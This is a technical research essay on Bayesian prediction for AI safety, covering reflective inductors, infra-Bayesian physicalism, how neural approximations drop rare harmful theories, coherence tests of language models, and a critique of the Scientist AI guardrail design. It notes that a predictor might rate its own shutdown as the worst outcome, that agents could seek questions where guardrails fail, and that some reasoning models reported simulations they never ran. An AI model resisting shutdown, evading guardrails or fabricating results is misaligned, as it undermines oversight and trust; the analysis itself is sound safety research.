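The assumption that a predictor's prior includes the actual universe is harder to satisfy when its forecasts affect that universe. The forecasts depend on the prior, so changing the prior to include the actual universe may change which universe is actual. To avoid this circularity, Meulemans and colleagues construct a *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. They prove that one exists, but not that it is unique.

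More than one forecast can be accurate even when a predictor accounts for its own effect on the world. Suppose depositors withdraw their money whenever the published probability of a bank failure is above 50%. The bank fails 90% of the time if they withdraw and 5% of the time if they don't, so forecasts of 90% and 5% would both be accurate. The convergence theorem guarantees accuracy in the long run, but it gives no reason to publish the 5% forecast, which makes the bank more likely to stay open.

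The new construction improves on a reflective oracle in handling programs that never produce an output, because these programs add nothing to the mixture. But it requires every predictor that uses it to have the same prior, and each program can make only a limited number of queries per output. The query limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so agents have to approximate. It affects a pure predictor much less, since a pure predictor can compute a forecast to any fixed precision with a limited number of queries. The shared prior is still a restriction if two companies build their predictors differently.

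A predictor that takes no actions, and so doesn't explore or plan, avoids some of the difficulties the paper describes. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never tries one and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach the best policy, even if their hypothesis class contains the truth.

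A predictor can still use its own output as evidence about similar systems. If two programs share most of their code, describing them together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately, so a simplicity prior gives extra weight to universes with similar programs. A predictor could use this to forecast what a copy of itself in another city will print. A real predictor might still lack the time to compute that forecast, even if its hypothesis class contained the right theory.

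### Which computations the universe runs

Both kinds of oracle let a predictor reason about worlds that contain predictors, but neither identifies which physical object is the predictor. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to do this without a bridge rule. Each hypothesis describes physical states together with the possible results of computations. As in ordinary infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions that leaves some of these states and results unspecified.

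A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then works out which computations the physical universe is running. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions for the lamp overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. In the overlapping part, the lamp behaves the same way whatever the output is, so the universe need not be running the program. The probability that the program isn't running is therefore at most 0.3.

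Kosoy argues that this test fails with ordinary probability. To conclude that the universe isn't running a program, we must be able to vary the program's output freely while leaving the physics unchanged. A single distribution removes that freedom because it already fixes the probability of each output, and the transform then counts nearly every program as running. For example, if the answer to 2 + 2 is fixed at 4, there is no alternative answer whose physical effects we could compare. A set of distributions can preserve the freedom by leaving the output open.

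A physicalist agent locates itself by asking where, and on which inputs, the universe runs the agent's source code, so it needs no separate rule to pick out one camera. Covering the camera with a towel is no longer a special case, because an exception triggered by a covered camera would require a very contrived change to physics. Theories that explain the agent's existence can gain credit. Simulated worlds no longer have the enormous advantage of a shorter bridge rule, though an attack through them remains possible.

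The framework is far from a working predictor. Kosoy and Appel developed it for finite sets, have no regret bounds for it, and don't know how to extend it naturally to quantum physics. The transform can establish that the universe is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look might reveal small details that depend on the program. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems but still considered the framework the best guess about naturalized induction.

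Because the transform can't rule out additional computations, the theory only allows preferences under which running more of them never makes an outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, it implies that death is the worst outcome and that extra copies of itself can never be bad. Kosoy regards the conflict between this principle and human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory.

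If we remove the actions and keep only the hypotheses and the bridge transform, there are no preferences for the principle to constrain. But the theory evaluates agents by their losses and has no separate rule for making forecasts. If we build a predictor by treating forecasts as actions and giving it a loss that depends only on its own history, the principle applies again. The predictor's shutdown would then count as the worst possible outcome, even if the predictor couldn't prevent it.

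## What neural approximations of a posterior lose

A real predictor has to replace the exact posterior P_n with an approximation Q, and a large predictor would almost certainly compute Q with a neural network. In small problems, researchers can compute P_n and measure how far Q is from it. They can't compute P_n for large language models, so they test whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, as probabilities from an exact posterior would be.

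### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The hard part of Bayes' rule is the final rescaling, which requires multiplying each theory's prior by the probability it assigns to the data, then adding up the products over all theories. The product is often easy to compute for any one theory, but the sum can have far too many terms. For example, if each theory is a set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 10^30 theories.

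Some problems can be solved without adding up all the terms, but Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that the general problem is NP-hard. A belief network is a diagram of which quantities directly affect the probabilities of which others. If each variable in a logical formula is set by flipping a fair coin, the probability that the formula is true is above zero exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies it. A fast method for computing such probabilities would therefore also determine whether a formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows a fast method for doing that.

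Approximating the posterior doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off. If it is on, an alarm sounds whenever the formula is true. If it is off, the alarm sounds with probability 2^-200. We hear the alarm. If nothing satisfies the formula, the switch must be off, but if even one setting does, the odds are at least 2^100 to 1 that the switch is on. An estimate within 0.4 of the exact posterior would therefore show whether the formula can be satisfied. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* credits the general result about approximation to Dagum and Luby in 1993, and concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem.

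### Fitting, sampling and learning to sample

*Variational inference* approximates the posterior with a distribution that has a simpler shape. It searches a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves, for the member closest to the posterior. This replaces a difficult sum or integral with an optimisation problem (*Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2021).

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) takes a random walk through the theories. In a simple version, each step proposes a small change to the current theory. The walk accepts any change that raises the posterior. If a change would lower the posterior to a third of its current value, the walk accepts it with probability 1/3. This rule uses only the ratio of the two posteriors, so MCMC avoids computing the difficult sum. In the long run, the walk spends time on each theory in proportion to its posterior.

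A *GFlowNet*, short for generative flow network, is a neural network that learns to produce samples directly. It builds a theory in steps, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram of causes and effects, as in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022). Training aims to make its chance of producing each theory proportional to a reward, which here is the theory's prior times the probability it gave to the data. If only one sequence of steps leads to each theory, the training target is

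Z × (chance of producing the theory) = reward of the theory

where Z is a number that the network also learns. Since the chances add up to 1, Z must end up equal to the sum that was too hard to compute. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Researchers call this *amortized* inference, because the expensive part happens once, during training, and each later sample is cheap.

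### A posterior with two peaks

Suppose a predictor has to estimate the pressure at which a tank will burst. Its posterior gives 90% probability to theories in which the tank is sound and bursts at about 30 bar, and 10% to theories in which it has a hidden crack and bursts at about 20 bar. Within each group, the bursting pressure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bar. Under the exact posterior, the tank has a 10% chance of bursting if filled to 25 bar.

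Now fit a single bell curve to this posterior. The *forward* KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with Q when P_n is true. The *reverse* KL divergence swaps the two, and is the expected extra loss from predicting with P_n when Q is true. Each prefers a different curve:

| Bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chance of bursting at 25 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 30 bar, standard deviation 1 | 4.7 nats | 0.11 nats | 3 in 10 million |
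| Centre 29 bar, standard deviation 3.2 | 0.83 nats | 2.6 nats | 10% |

Variational methods usually minimise reverse KL, so they fit the narrow curve and drop the crack. They use reverse KL because it is an average over Q, which is easy to sample from, while forward KL is an average over P_n, which nobody can compute. But averaging over Q also means that a region where Q has almost no weight adds very little to the divergence. Dropping a peak with posterior weight w adds only ln(1/(1 − w)), which is about 0.11 nats for the crack and 0.01 nats for a peak with 1% of the weight. This penalty doesn't depend on what the dropped theories predict.

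The wide curve gives the right answer to the 25-bar question, but it puts about a quarter of its probability between 23 and 27 bar, where the exact posterior has almost none. It puts the chance that a fill to 27 bar bursts the tank at 26%, when the right figure is 10%. A mixture of two bell curves could match both peaks. But in a problem with thousands of dimensions, nobody knows how many peaks to allow for, and a search that starts near one may never find the others.

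Leaving out the possibility of a crack would barely change average accuracy. Suppose the 25-bar question is one of 1,000 about the tank, and the narrow curve matches the exact posterior on all the others. The omission then raises the expected log loss by about 0.0012 nats per question. But a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% risk would stop the fill under P_n and allow it under Q.

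Samplers can also miss the crack. Fard (2025) describes how MCMC gets trapped when regions of very low probability separate the peaks. The posterior halfway between the tank's two peaks is about 240,000 times lower than at the main peak, so a walk in small steps will rarely cross. Doubling the distance between the peaks would make that factor about 5 × 10^21. The samples from the main peak still look as if they have converged. Starting several walks in different places makes it more likely that one finds the crack, but the share of walks that end up there depends on where they started, not on the posterior.

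Independent samples from the exact posterior would be much safer. A theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from a set of 1,000 such samples about 37% of the time, and from a set of 5,000 less than 1% of the time.

### Do GFlowNets learn the right distribution?

A trained GFlowNet produces independent samples, but possibly from the wrong distribution. If it trains only on theories it generated itself, it can't learn about a peak it has never reached. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) shows this with a single row of states, where the sampler either stops or moves on at each state and a high reward is at the far end. Training failed to converge in a reasonable number of iterations. If an untrained sampler stops half the time at each state, it gets through 20 states about once in a million attempts, and until then the reward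 has no effect on its training loss.

Adding random exploration isn't always enough. In an example from *Avoid What You Know* (2026), a sampler trained with occasional random steps kept drawing from a region it already approximated well and misrepresented other regions of high probability. Some failures are unrelated to exploration. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024) gives simple combinations of building steps and rewards for which a GFlowNet that generates graphs fails. It also proves that GFlowNets can learn any distribution over trees, given suitable building steps.

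GFlowNets had already succeeded in drug discovery and in reconstructing evolutionary trees before da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) examined when they learn the correct distribution, in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected training loss to the mismatch between the sampler's output and its target, and analyses how quickly training converges. Bounding the mismatch this way requires the average loss over all relevant paths, including those the sampler rarely takes.

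The most direct way to test a neural approximation is on a problem small enough to solve exactly. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) did this for a distribution over masks that each switch off parts of a neural network. Its GFlowNet approximation needed about 1% of the exact method's computation. It was very close to the exact distribution on three measures of similarity, though the small remaining differences were statistically significant. As a baseline for differences due to chance, the study used a fresh set of 100,000 samples from the exact distribution. The confidence intervals for the GFlowNet and this baseline overlapped in 44% of cases on one measure, 42% on another and 14% on the third.

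This is a good result for an approximation that needs so little computation, but all three measures summarise the whole distribution, so a GFlowNet could do well on them and still miss a rare mask.

### Neural networks with a known or nearly known posterior

In a *Bayesian neural network*, each setting of the network's weights is a theory, and the forecast is an average over settings. Wenzel and colleagues used MCMC to sample carefully from the posterior over these settings in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). The averaged forecasts were systematically worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way.

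*Cooling* the posterior improved the forecasts. This means raising prior times likelihood to the power 1/T, for a temperature T below 1, and rescaling. For the image classifier ResNet-20, a temperature far below 1 significantly improved accuracy on new images. Cooling counts the evidence more than once, unlike the tempered posteriors discussed earlier, which count it less than once. It also reduces the weight of less probable theories. In the tank example, a temperature of 1/2 cuts the weight of the crack from 10% to 1.2%, and a temperature of 1/10 cuts it to about 3 in 10 billion.

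Wenzel and colleagues asked why anyone should approximate the posterior more accurately if the exact posterior predicts poorly. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues studied that posterior more closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the slope of the posterior to take longer steps than a random walk can. They computed every step on the entire training set and spread the sampling over hundreds of Google's TPU chips. Cooling was mostly unnecessary in their experiments, and they traced much of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the images.

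They also found that the HMC forecasts were surprisingly poor under *distribution shift*, when the test images differ from the training images, for example through added noise. This can happen even with an exact posterior. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The data then contain no information about the weights attached to that pixel, so those weights stay as random as they were under the prior. If noise makes the pixel brighter in a test image, the random weights affect the forecast. Ordinary training often pulls unused weights towards zero, so a cruder method can do better here. Moving Q closer to P_n can therefore move it further from P*, as in the rain example, where the faster computer made a lucky forecast worse.

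*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) calls it surprising that cooling the posterior helps, because the ordinary posterior should be the right one if the model is well specified and the inference is exact. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) recommends HMC as the reference for testing methods that need less computation, if it has enough samples and good settings, but describes variational inference as the scalable default for deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for a return to sampling, common samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability, and HMC was very slow in high dimensions.

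The networks in these tests can be very small. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) first checks its sampler on a target distribution with two separated regions and a known formula, then applies it to classifiers with 528 to 1,280 weights. A language model with a billion weights is about a million times larger than these classifiers.

Another way to get a reference is to give a language model a problem whose posterior is easy to compute. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt contained the prior, all the relevant probabilities and the results so far, and the model had to return a posterior over the eight classes. Each class was the true one in one run per world, for a total of 40 runs.

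Without written reasoning, all five open models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent's performance throughout.

In a harder version, the probabilities had no simple formula and required simulation. Reasoning models identified the need for simulation, but some gave results from simulations they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the reference. So extra computation can remove almost all of the difference between Q and P_n if somebody supplies the theories and their probabilities, but a predictor of the whole world would have to produce both itself.

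Filbry and colleagues chose forward KL as their score because it penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis too early. But it penalises the loss of a rare theory only lightly. The team raised every probability below one in a million to that level before scoring, so the penalty for giving zero probability to a theory with a posterior of 1 in 1,000 would be about 0.006 nats.

### Forecasts that shouldn't drift

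When nobody knows the exact posterior, researchers can still look for mistakes that no exact posterior would make. In the town with two theories of the weather, the predictor's first forecast of rain was 0.4. Suppose it makes up the first day's weather using that forecast, updates as if the day were real, and then forecasts the second day. It makes up rain 40% of the time and then forecasts 0.5. It makes up a dry day 60% of the time and then forecasts 1/3. The average is

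0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4

which equals the original forecast. This is an example of the *martingale property*. For data whose order doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor can't shift its forecast on average by learning from data it has made up.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 simulated coin tosses and had it continue the sequence many times. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further tosses, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They kept the continuations fairly short because small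 errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instead asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each one repeatedly. In the example they plot, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with a few that the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did training the model to match its own later probabilities.

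Reducing drift didn't always improve the probabilities. On one set of commonsense questions, starting with five of Llama's own answers raised its calibration error (the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy) from 0.127 to 0.197. Adding the extra training lowered the error to 0.067. A model could also pass the martingale test perfectly by choosing its first answer at random and repeating it forever, because its average forecast would never change.

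### Bets against a language model

Other tests compare a model's answers to related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten such checks, with 500 sets of related questions for each. The negation check, for example, tests whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100%. An inconsistency counted as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check 58% of the time and the paraphrase check, where two wordings of the same question should get the same probability, 56% of the time.

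More consistent models were usually more accurate, but this depended on the consistency check. On the forecasting-site questions, consistency on the check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) correlated with accuracy at 0.92. On questions from news articles, the correlation for the negation check was −0.36. Answering 50% to every question would pass several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers until they agreed. It did better on the checks they used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

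Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a single measure for all the inconsistencies in a set of answers. They asked 15 models about stock returns on 100 stock-days and computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. A profit of 1 cent means that the answers can be made coherent by changing each probability by at most 1 percentage point, and that at least one probability must change by that much.

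OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had an average guaranteed loss of 0.2 cents per dollar, and Mistral Small 3.2's was 20 cents. The other results came mostly from GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also increased it. Averaging five answers to each question helped only slightly, because 95% of the questions got the same answer all five times. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, but a predictor of the whole world could never put all related statements in one prompt.

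The test by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, is closest to what the Scientist AI would have to do when it averages over possible explanations. In one item, several news sources of uncertain reliability disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model gives the probability of closure directly. In separate conversations, it also gives the probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful or careless. For this item, the correct numbers are

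0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

so the direct answer should also be 0.307. Potash gave seven current models the same 1,590 prompts and measured the gap between the two routes in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some questions appeared in three wordings, to separate random variation from gaps that persist however the question is put.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
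|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over fewer questions, so it can exceed the average gap.)

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from random variation, which averaging would reduce. Gemini's answers vary about as much with the wording, but they also have gaps that persist across wordings. Those gaps differ from question to question, so neither averaging nor a fixed correction would remove them. The estimates of persistent gaps are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons per model. The difference from o1-mini's results is encouraging, though Potash's questions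 are also much more controlled than forecasts about the world.

More reasoning didn't close the gaps. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and the wording that produced more reasoning didn't make any model more coherent than the other wordings did. Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, so these results don't contradict theirs.

Two other studies measured how closely models' updates follow Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models that had not been fine-tuned, the larger and more capable ones updated more coherently. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updates got worse over long interactions.

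### What more computation would restore

The regret guarantee holds for forecasts from the exact posterior. To see how approximation weakens it, suppose each of Q's forecasts gives the actual outcome at least 99% of the probability that the exact forecast gives it. Each forecast can then add about 0.01 nats of loss, so after n forecasts

Q's total log loss ≤ theory's total log loss + ln(1/w) + 0.01 × n

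where w is the theory's prior weight. With a million equally weighted theories, ln(1/w) is 13.8 nats, but after 10,000 forecasts the new term is 100 nats. More computation makes each error smaller. To restore a fixed limit, though, the errors have to shrink fast enough over time that their total stays finite.

If Q has dropped a theory, there may be no useful limit at all. The narrow curve for the tank loses 15 nats if a fill to 25 bar bursts it, where the exact posterior loses 2.3. A predictor that saves work by updating its last approximation, instead of starting again from the full record, also makes the loss permanent once a theory's weight reaches zero. (A predictor that chooses a short list of theories in advance and updates them exactly keeps the original guarantee relative to the theories on its list.)

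Whether more computation can recover a theory that Q dropped depends on how Q lost it. Longer runs help MCMC in principle, though the number of steps needed may be infeasible, and better exploration helps a GFlowNet. Running a variational fit for longer doesn't help if its family can represent only one peak. More computation may also fail to improve calibration away from the data, since the HMC forecasts were poor under distribution shift even though they came from one of the best available approximations of P_n.

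Reasoning, code and joint questions all improved coherence, but some of the gaps Potash found persisted across rewordings. None of these studies shows whether the remaining gaps would disappear with much more computation. Training for coherence may also do little for accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama this way, its accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions stayed within about one percentage point of its score when asked directly.

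We know least about whether neural approximations keep rare theories that predict harm. Potash used only items where the main probabilities were between 10% and 90%, and Filbry and colleagues' score hardly changes when a rare theory disappears. Coherence tests can't detect this loss, because the narrow curve that ignores the crack is a coherent probability distribution, and nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. To detect it, a test would need a problem whose known posterior includes a rare theory that predicts harm, and a separate score for the probability the model gives that theory.

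## The 2026 Scientist AI Predictor and its assumptions

The Scientist AI would be a neural approximation of a posterior over theories of the whole world, so all the difficulties in the earlier sections apply to it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (current version July 2026), Bengio and colleagues address each difficulty in their design. They assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth, treat limited computation as a source of uncertainty, and give the predictor variables for its own published answers. The paper sets out requirements for a training method and bases its arguments on them, but nobody has yet built a full system that meets them.

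### From documents to released probabilities

Before training, software sorts every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become *factual* records. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source wrote or said something. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it becomes the true statement that somebody said it. If the source made a claim, its truth becomes a hidden variable, and the predictor has to give it a probability.

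The predictor, Q, takes a question and some context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Q can answer directly or use a second network, the *Explainer*, which suggests hidden facts that might be relevant to the question.

Ordinary program code, called the *scaffold*, then releases or withholds the answer. It uses Q to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. Q gives this a probability of 55%, but it also gives a 30% chance that releasing that figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the 55% figure.

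Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *accurate* if it approaches the exact posterior P_n, allows for the intended meaning of each question, and is rarely confident where P_n isn't. None of these conditions involves the true distribution P*.

The condition about meaning is hard to meet because most records are communication acts, so the hidden variable "compound C is toxic" might come to stand for "people say that C is toxic". Bengio and colleagues expect compression to prevent this. A single fact about C can explain laboratory results, hospital records and warnings in several languages, while a variable about what people say would need a separate explanation for each. This should work if measurements and opinions sometimes disagree in the data. If they never do, both meanings fit equally well, and the design requires Q to remain uncertain between them.

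### A correct model somewhere in the class

Each theory in the class is a *causal model*, a program that takes any statement and returns a rule for determining whether it is true. The rule can depend on finitely many other statements and on random noise. A causal model is *correct* if conditioning the prior on it gives exactly P*. The paper's Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct model exists. Since every causal model has positive prior probability, this requirement amounts to realizability.

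Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by noting that a model can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any procedure that a person could follow by fixed rules, so the class of models should include every known scientific model.

This is a good reason to think the class contains every theory scientists could write down, but a weaker reason to think it contains the truth. The thesis is about procedures, so it doesn't resolve Sterkenburg's doubt about whether nature is computable. Known scientific models also leave things out, while a correct model has to give the right probability for every statement in the language, including what a particular person will write in a diary next week. Bengio and colleagues note that physics and chemistry can coexist in one causal model. But a model that uses chemistry's approximations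 wherever exact physics is too slow to compute is not correct by their definition, even if it is useful.

The prior also has to be right about how people collect data. P* covers both which statements are true and which end up in the dataset, but the equations of a causal model cover only which are true. For example, newspapers report on collapsed bridges far more often than on standing ones. If the prior gets this tendency wrong, conditioning it on a perfect model of bridges still won't give P*.

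Even if a correct model exists, it may have almost no weight for a very long time, because the prior favours short descriptions exponentially. Suppose it is 10 million bits (about a megabyte) longer than a good approximation, and the approximation's log loss is a thousandth of a bit higher per record. It then takes about 10 billion records to cancel the approximation's prior advantage. Until then, P_n mostly follows the approximation. This hardly affects the average forecast, but the approximation may be badly wrong about a rare hazard. If the two models make the same predictions on all the available records, the evidence never offsets the correct model's lower prior.

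### What the data can settle

Bengio and colleagues also require the data to be *informative*. As records accumulate, they must provide as much information about the causal model as all observable facts together would. Even then, observations cannot distinguish between some models. For example, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds in one model, and the reverse is true in another, but it matters little which is right.

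Ambiguities about causation matter more. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't find the correct causal model without acting or making causal assumptions, because two things may be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because of how the data were selected. The post was about the 2025 proposal, but the objection applies to the 2026 design too. The design partly addresses it by including past experiments in the data and excluding models in which an effect comes before its cause. Where several theories still fit equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say the system will average over them and won't seek out an experiment to decide between them. A user who needs to know which theory is right will have to run the experiment.

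Without realizability, informative data don't guarantee that the posterior will settle, as the fair coin from the section on misspecification shows. Under the predictor's prior, one of its two biased theories is true, and enough tosses will reveal which. The definition measures information under the prior, so the tosses count as fully informative. But the coin is fair, so the posterior never settles on either theory.

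This matters because the paper's accuracy argument needs P_n to settle down as the data grow (Proposition 4.16). Bengio and colleagues cite informative data as the condition for this, but the step also depends on realizability. If a correct model has prior weight w, the inequality behind the regret bound gives, for any event A,

prior probability of A ≥ w × P*(A)

Let A be the event that the predictor's probability for some statement never settles. A Bayesian predictor gives A a prior probability of zero, by the martingale property from the previous section. The inequality then makes P*(A) zero too. But without a correct model, w is zero and the inequality does not limit P*(A).

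Another requirement is that every future statement share its causal mechanism with some past statement, so that what the predictor learned from old events applies to new ones. In the pressure tank example, if one mechanism determines whether a tank bursts at any given pressure, a fill to 15 bar meets this requirement because it shares that mechanism with thousands of earlier fills. But those fills only went up to 10 bar, so the records don't determine what the mechanism does at 15.

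### Answers that need more computation

Even if P_n puts most of its weight on a correct model, Q still has to compute what that model implies. Bengio and colleagues call a statement *deducible* from some facts if the prior, conditioned on those facts, gives it a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They don't assume that Q can recognise which statements are deducible. For example, if the prior respects arithmetic, even remote digits of pi are deducible, though Q can't compute them.

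Q's answers therefore mix uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about P_n. Suppose Q gives a 5% chance that a dam will fail this year. The evidence may leave a 5% chance of failure. Alternatively, the answer may depend on a long simulation that Q hasn't run, with a 95% chance that P_n is near 0 and a 5% chance that it is near 1. The paper suggests telling these cases apart by asking Q about P_n itself. When asked whether the probability of failure under P_n is below 1%, Q should answer close to 0% in the first case and about 95% in the second.

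The prior and the data determine P_n, so a statement about P_n can be deduced from them even if it concerns something unobservable, such as a person's intentions. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect Q to judge such statements correctly with enough computation, except when P_n lies exactly at the threshold.

However, the language must exclude some statements about P_n. One is "P_n gives this statement a probability below 1/2", which leads to the same contradiction as the earlier question about the number a predictor is about to print. The paper rules this statement out by admitting only statements with a definite truth value, but it doesn't give a general rule for recognising statements that lack one.

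The Explainer is the main tool for reducing uncertainty about P_n. Suppose Q, answering directly, gives a mathematical conjecture a probability of 0.5. The Explainer then suggests a lemma that might lead to a proof. Q gives the lemma a probability of 0.9, and gives the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.3 if it is false. The new answer is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885

The system has changed its answer without new data. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must also include the truth of that claim among its suggestions, which forces Q to take into account whether the source is right. But the Explainer has no such rule for possibilities nobody has mentioned. If it never suggests that a tank may have a hidden crack, averaging over its other suggestions won't account for that possibility.

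### Confident only when P_n is confident

Confident errors are the worst kind for safety, so Bengio and colleagues define *epistemic caution* using a tolerance ρ. The predictor Q fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 where P_n gives more than ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 where P_n gives less than 1 − ρ. With ρ at 2%, for example, Q fails if it puts a risk below 1% when P_n puts it above 2%. Q is epistemically cautious if the share of such failures among the questions it receives shrinks to zero as training continues.

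Proposition 4.14 states that the Scientist AI has this property. The proof is short, because the property can fail on a question only if Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2, and Assumption 4.13 is that the share of such questions shrinks to zero. So the proposition shows that Q would be cautious if it converged to P_n, but it gives no independent reason to expect convergence. The evidence on neural approximations in the previous section was mixed, and none of it came from a predictor on this scale.

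The guarantee also covers only typical questions. If Q fails on one question in a million and answers 10 million a day, it fails about ten times a day. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could seek out the questions on which the guardrail fails, as jailbreakers do. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial questions out of scope.

Catching errors in small probabilities requires a very small ρ. If P_n assigns a meltdown a probability of one in a thousand and Q assigns it one in a million, the two differ by less than 0.001. With ρ at 2%, this doesn't count as a failure, although Q understates the risk by a factor of 1,000. The proposition holds for every ρ, so enough training would correct the error, but it gives no bound on how much training that takes.

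A guardrail could allow for Q's errors by leaving a margin. If the limit on risk is 1% and Q is never off by more than 0.4 percentage points, the scaffold can accept anything that Q puts below 0.6%. Setting the margin requires knowing how large Q's errors can be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described confidence intervals around Q's answers as part of the system, which would let the system reject questions that Q can't answer reliably. But the paper leaves measuring this computational uncertainty to future work.

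Querying Q about P_n can't fully replace that measurement, because Q's answer comes from the same limited computation. A predictor whose theories of the tank no longer include the crack will probably also assign a high probability to P_n putting the risk below 1%.

Bengio and colleagues twice discuss the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. In the appendix, they reply that their accuracy claims apply only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Short of that limit, they rely on the Explainer, conservative margins, and a policy of withholding answers when uncertainty is large. The plan is reasonable, but two of its three parts need an estimate of how far Q is from P_n.

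Their other reply, about hidden goals, is that an approximation error doesn't reward the predictor for steering the world, and that errors will show up as higher training loss or greater uncertainty. The first point seems right to me. The second needs more support, because the bell curve that left out the crack had very little uncertainty, and the omission barely raised its average loss. The design does require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so such an omission would raise the loss more. But training would still need some way to detect that P_n includes the crack.

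### Variables for the predictor's own answers

Any question about the world may depend on what the predictor has told people, so the language needs statements about the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues build the language in levels:

- Level 0 contains ordinary statements, such as "the bank will fail on Friday".
- Level 1 adds statements about the probabilities that the system releases for level 0 statements. Every variable has to be true or false, so there is one statement for each binary digit of the released probability.
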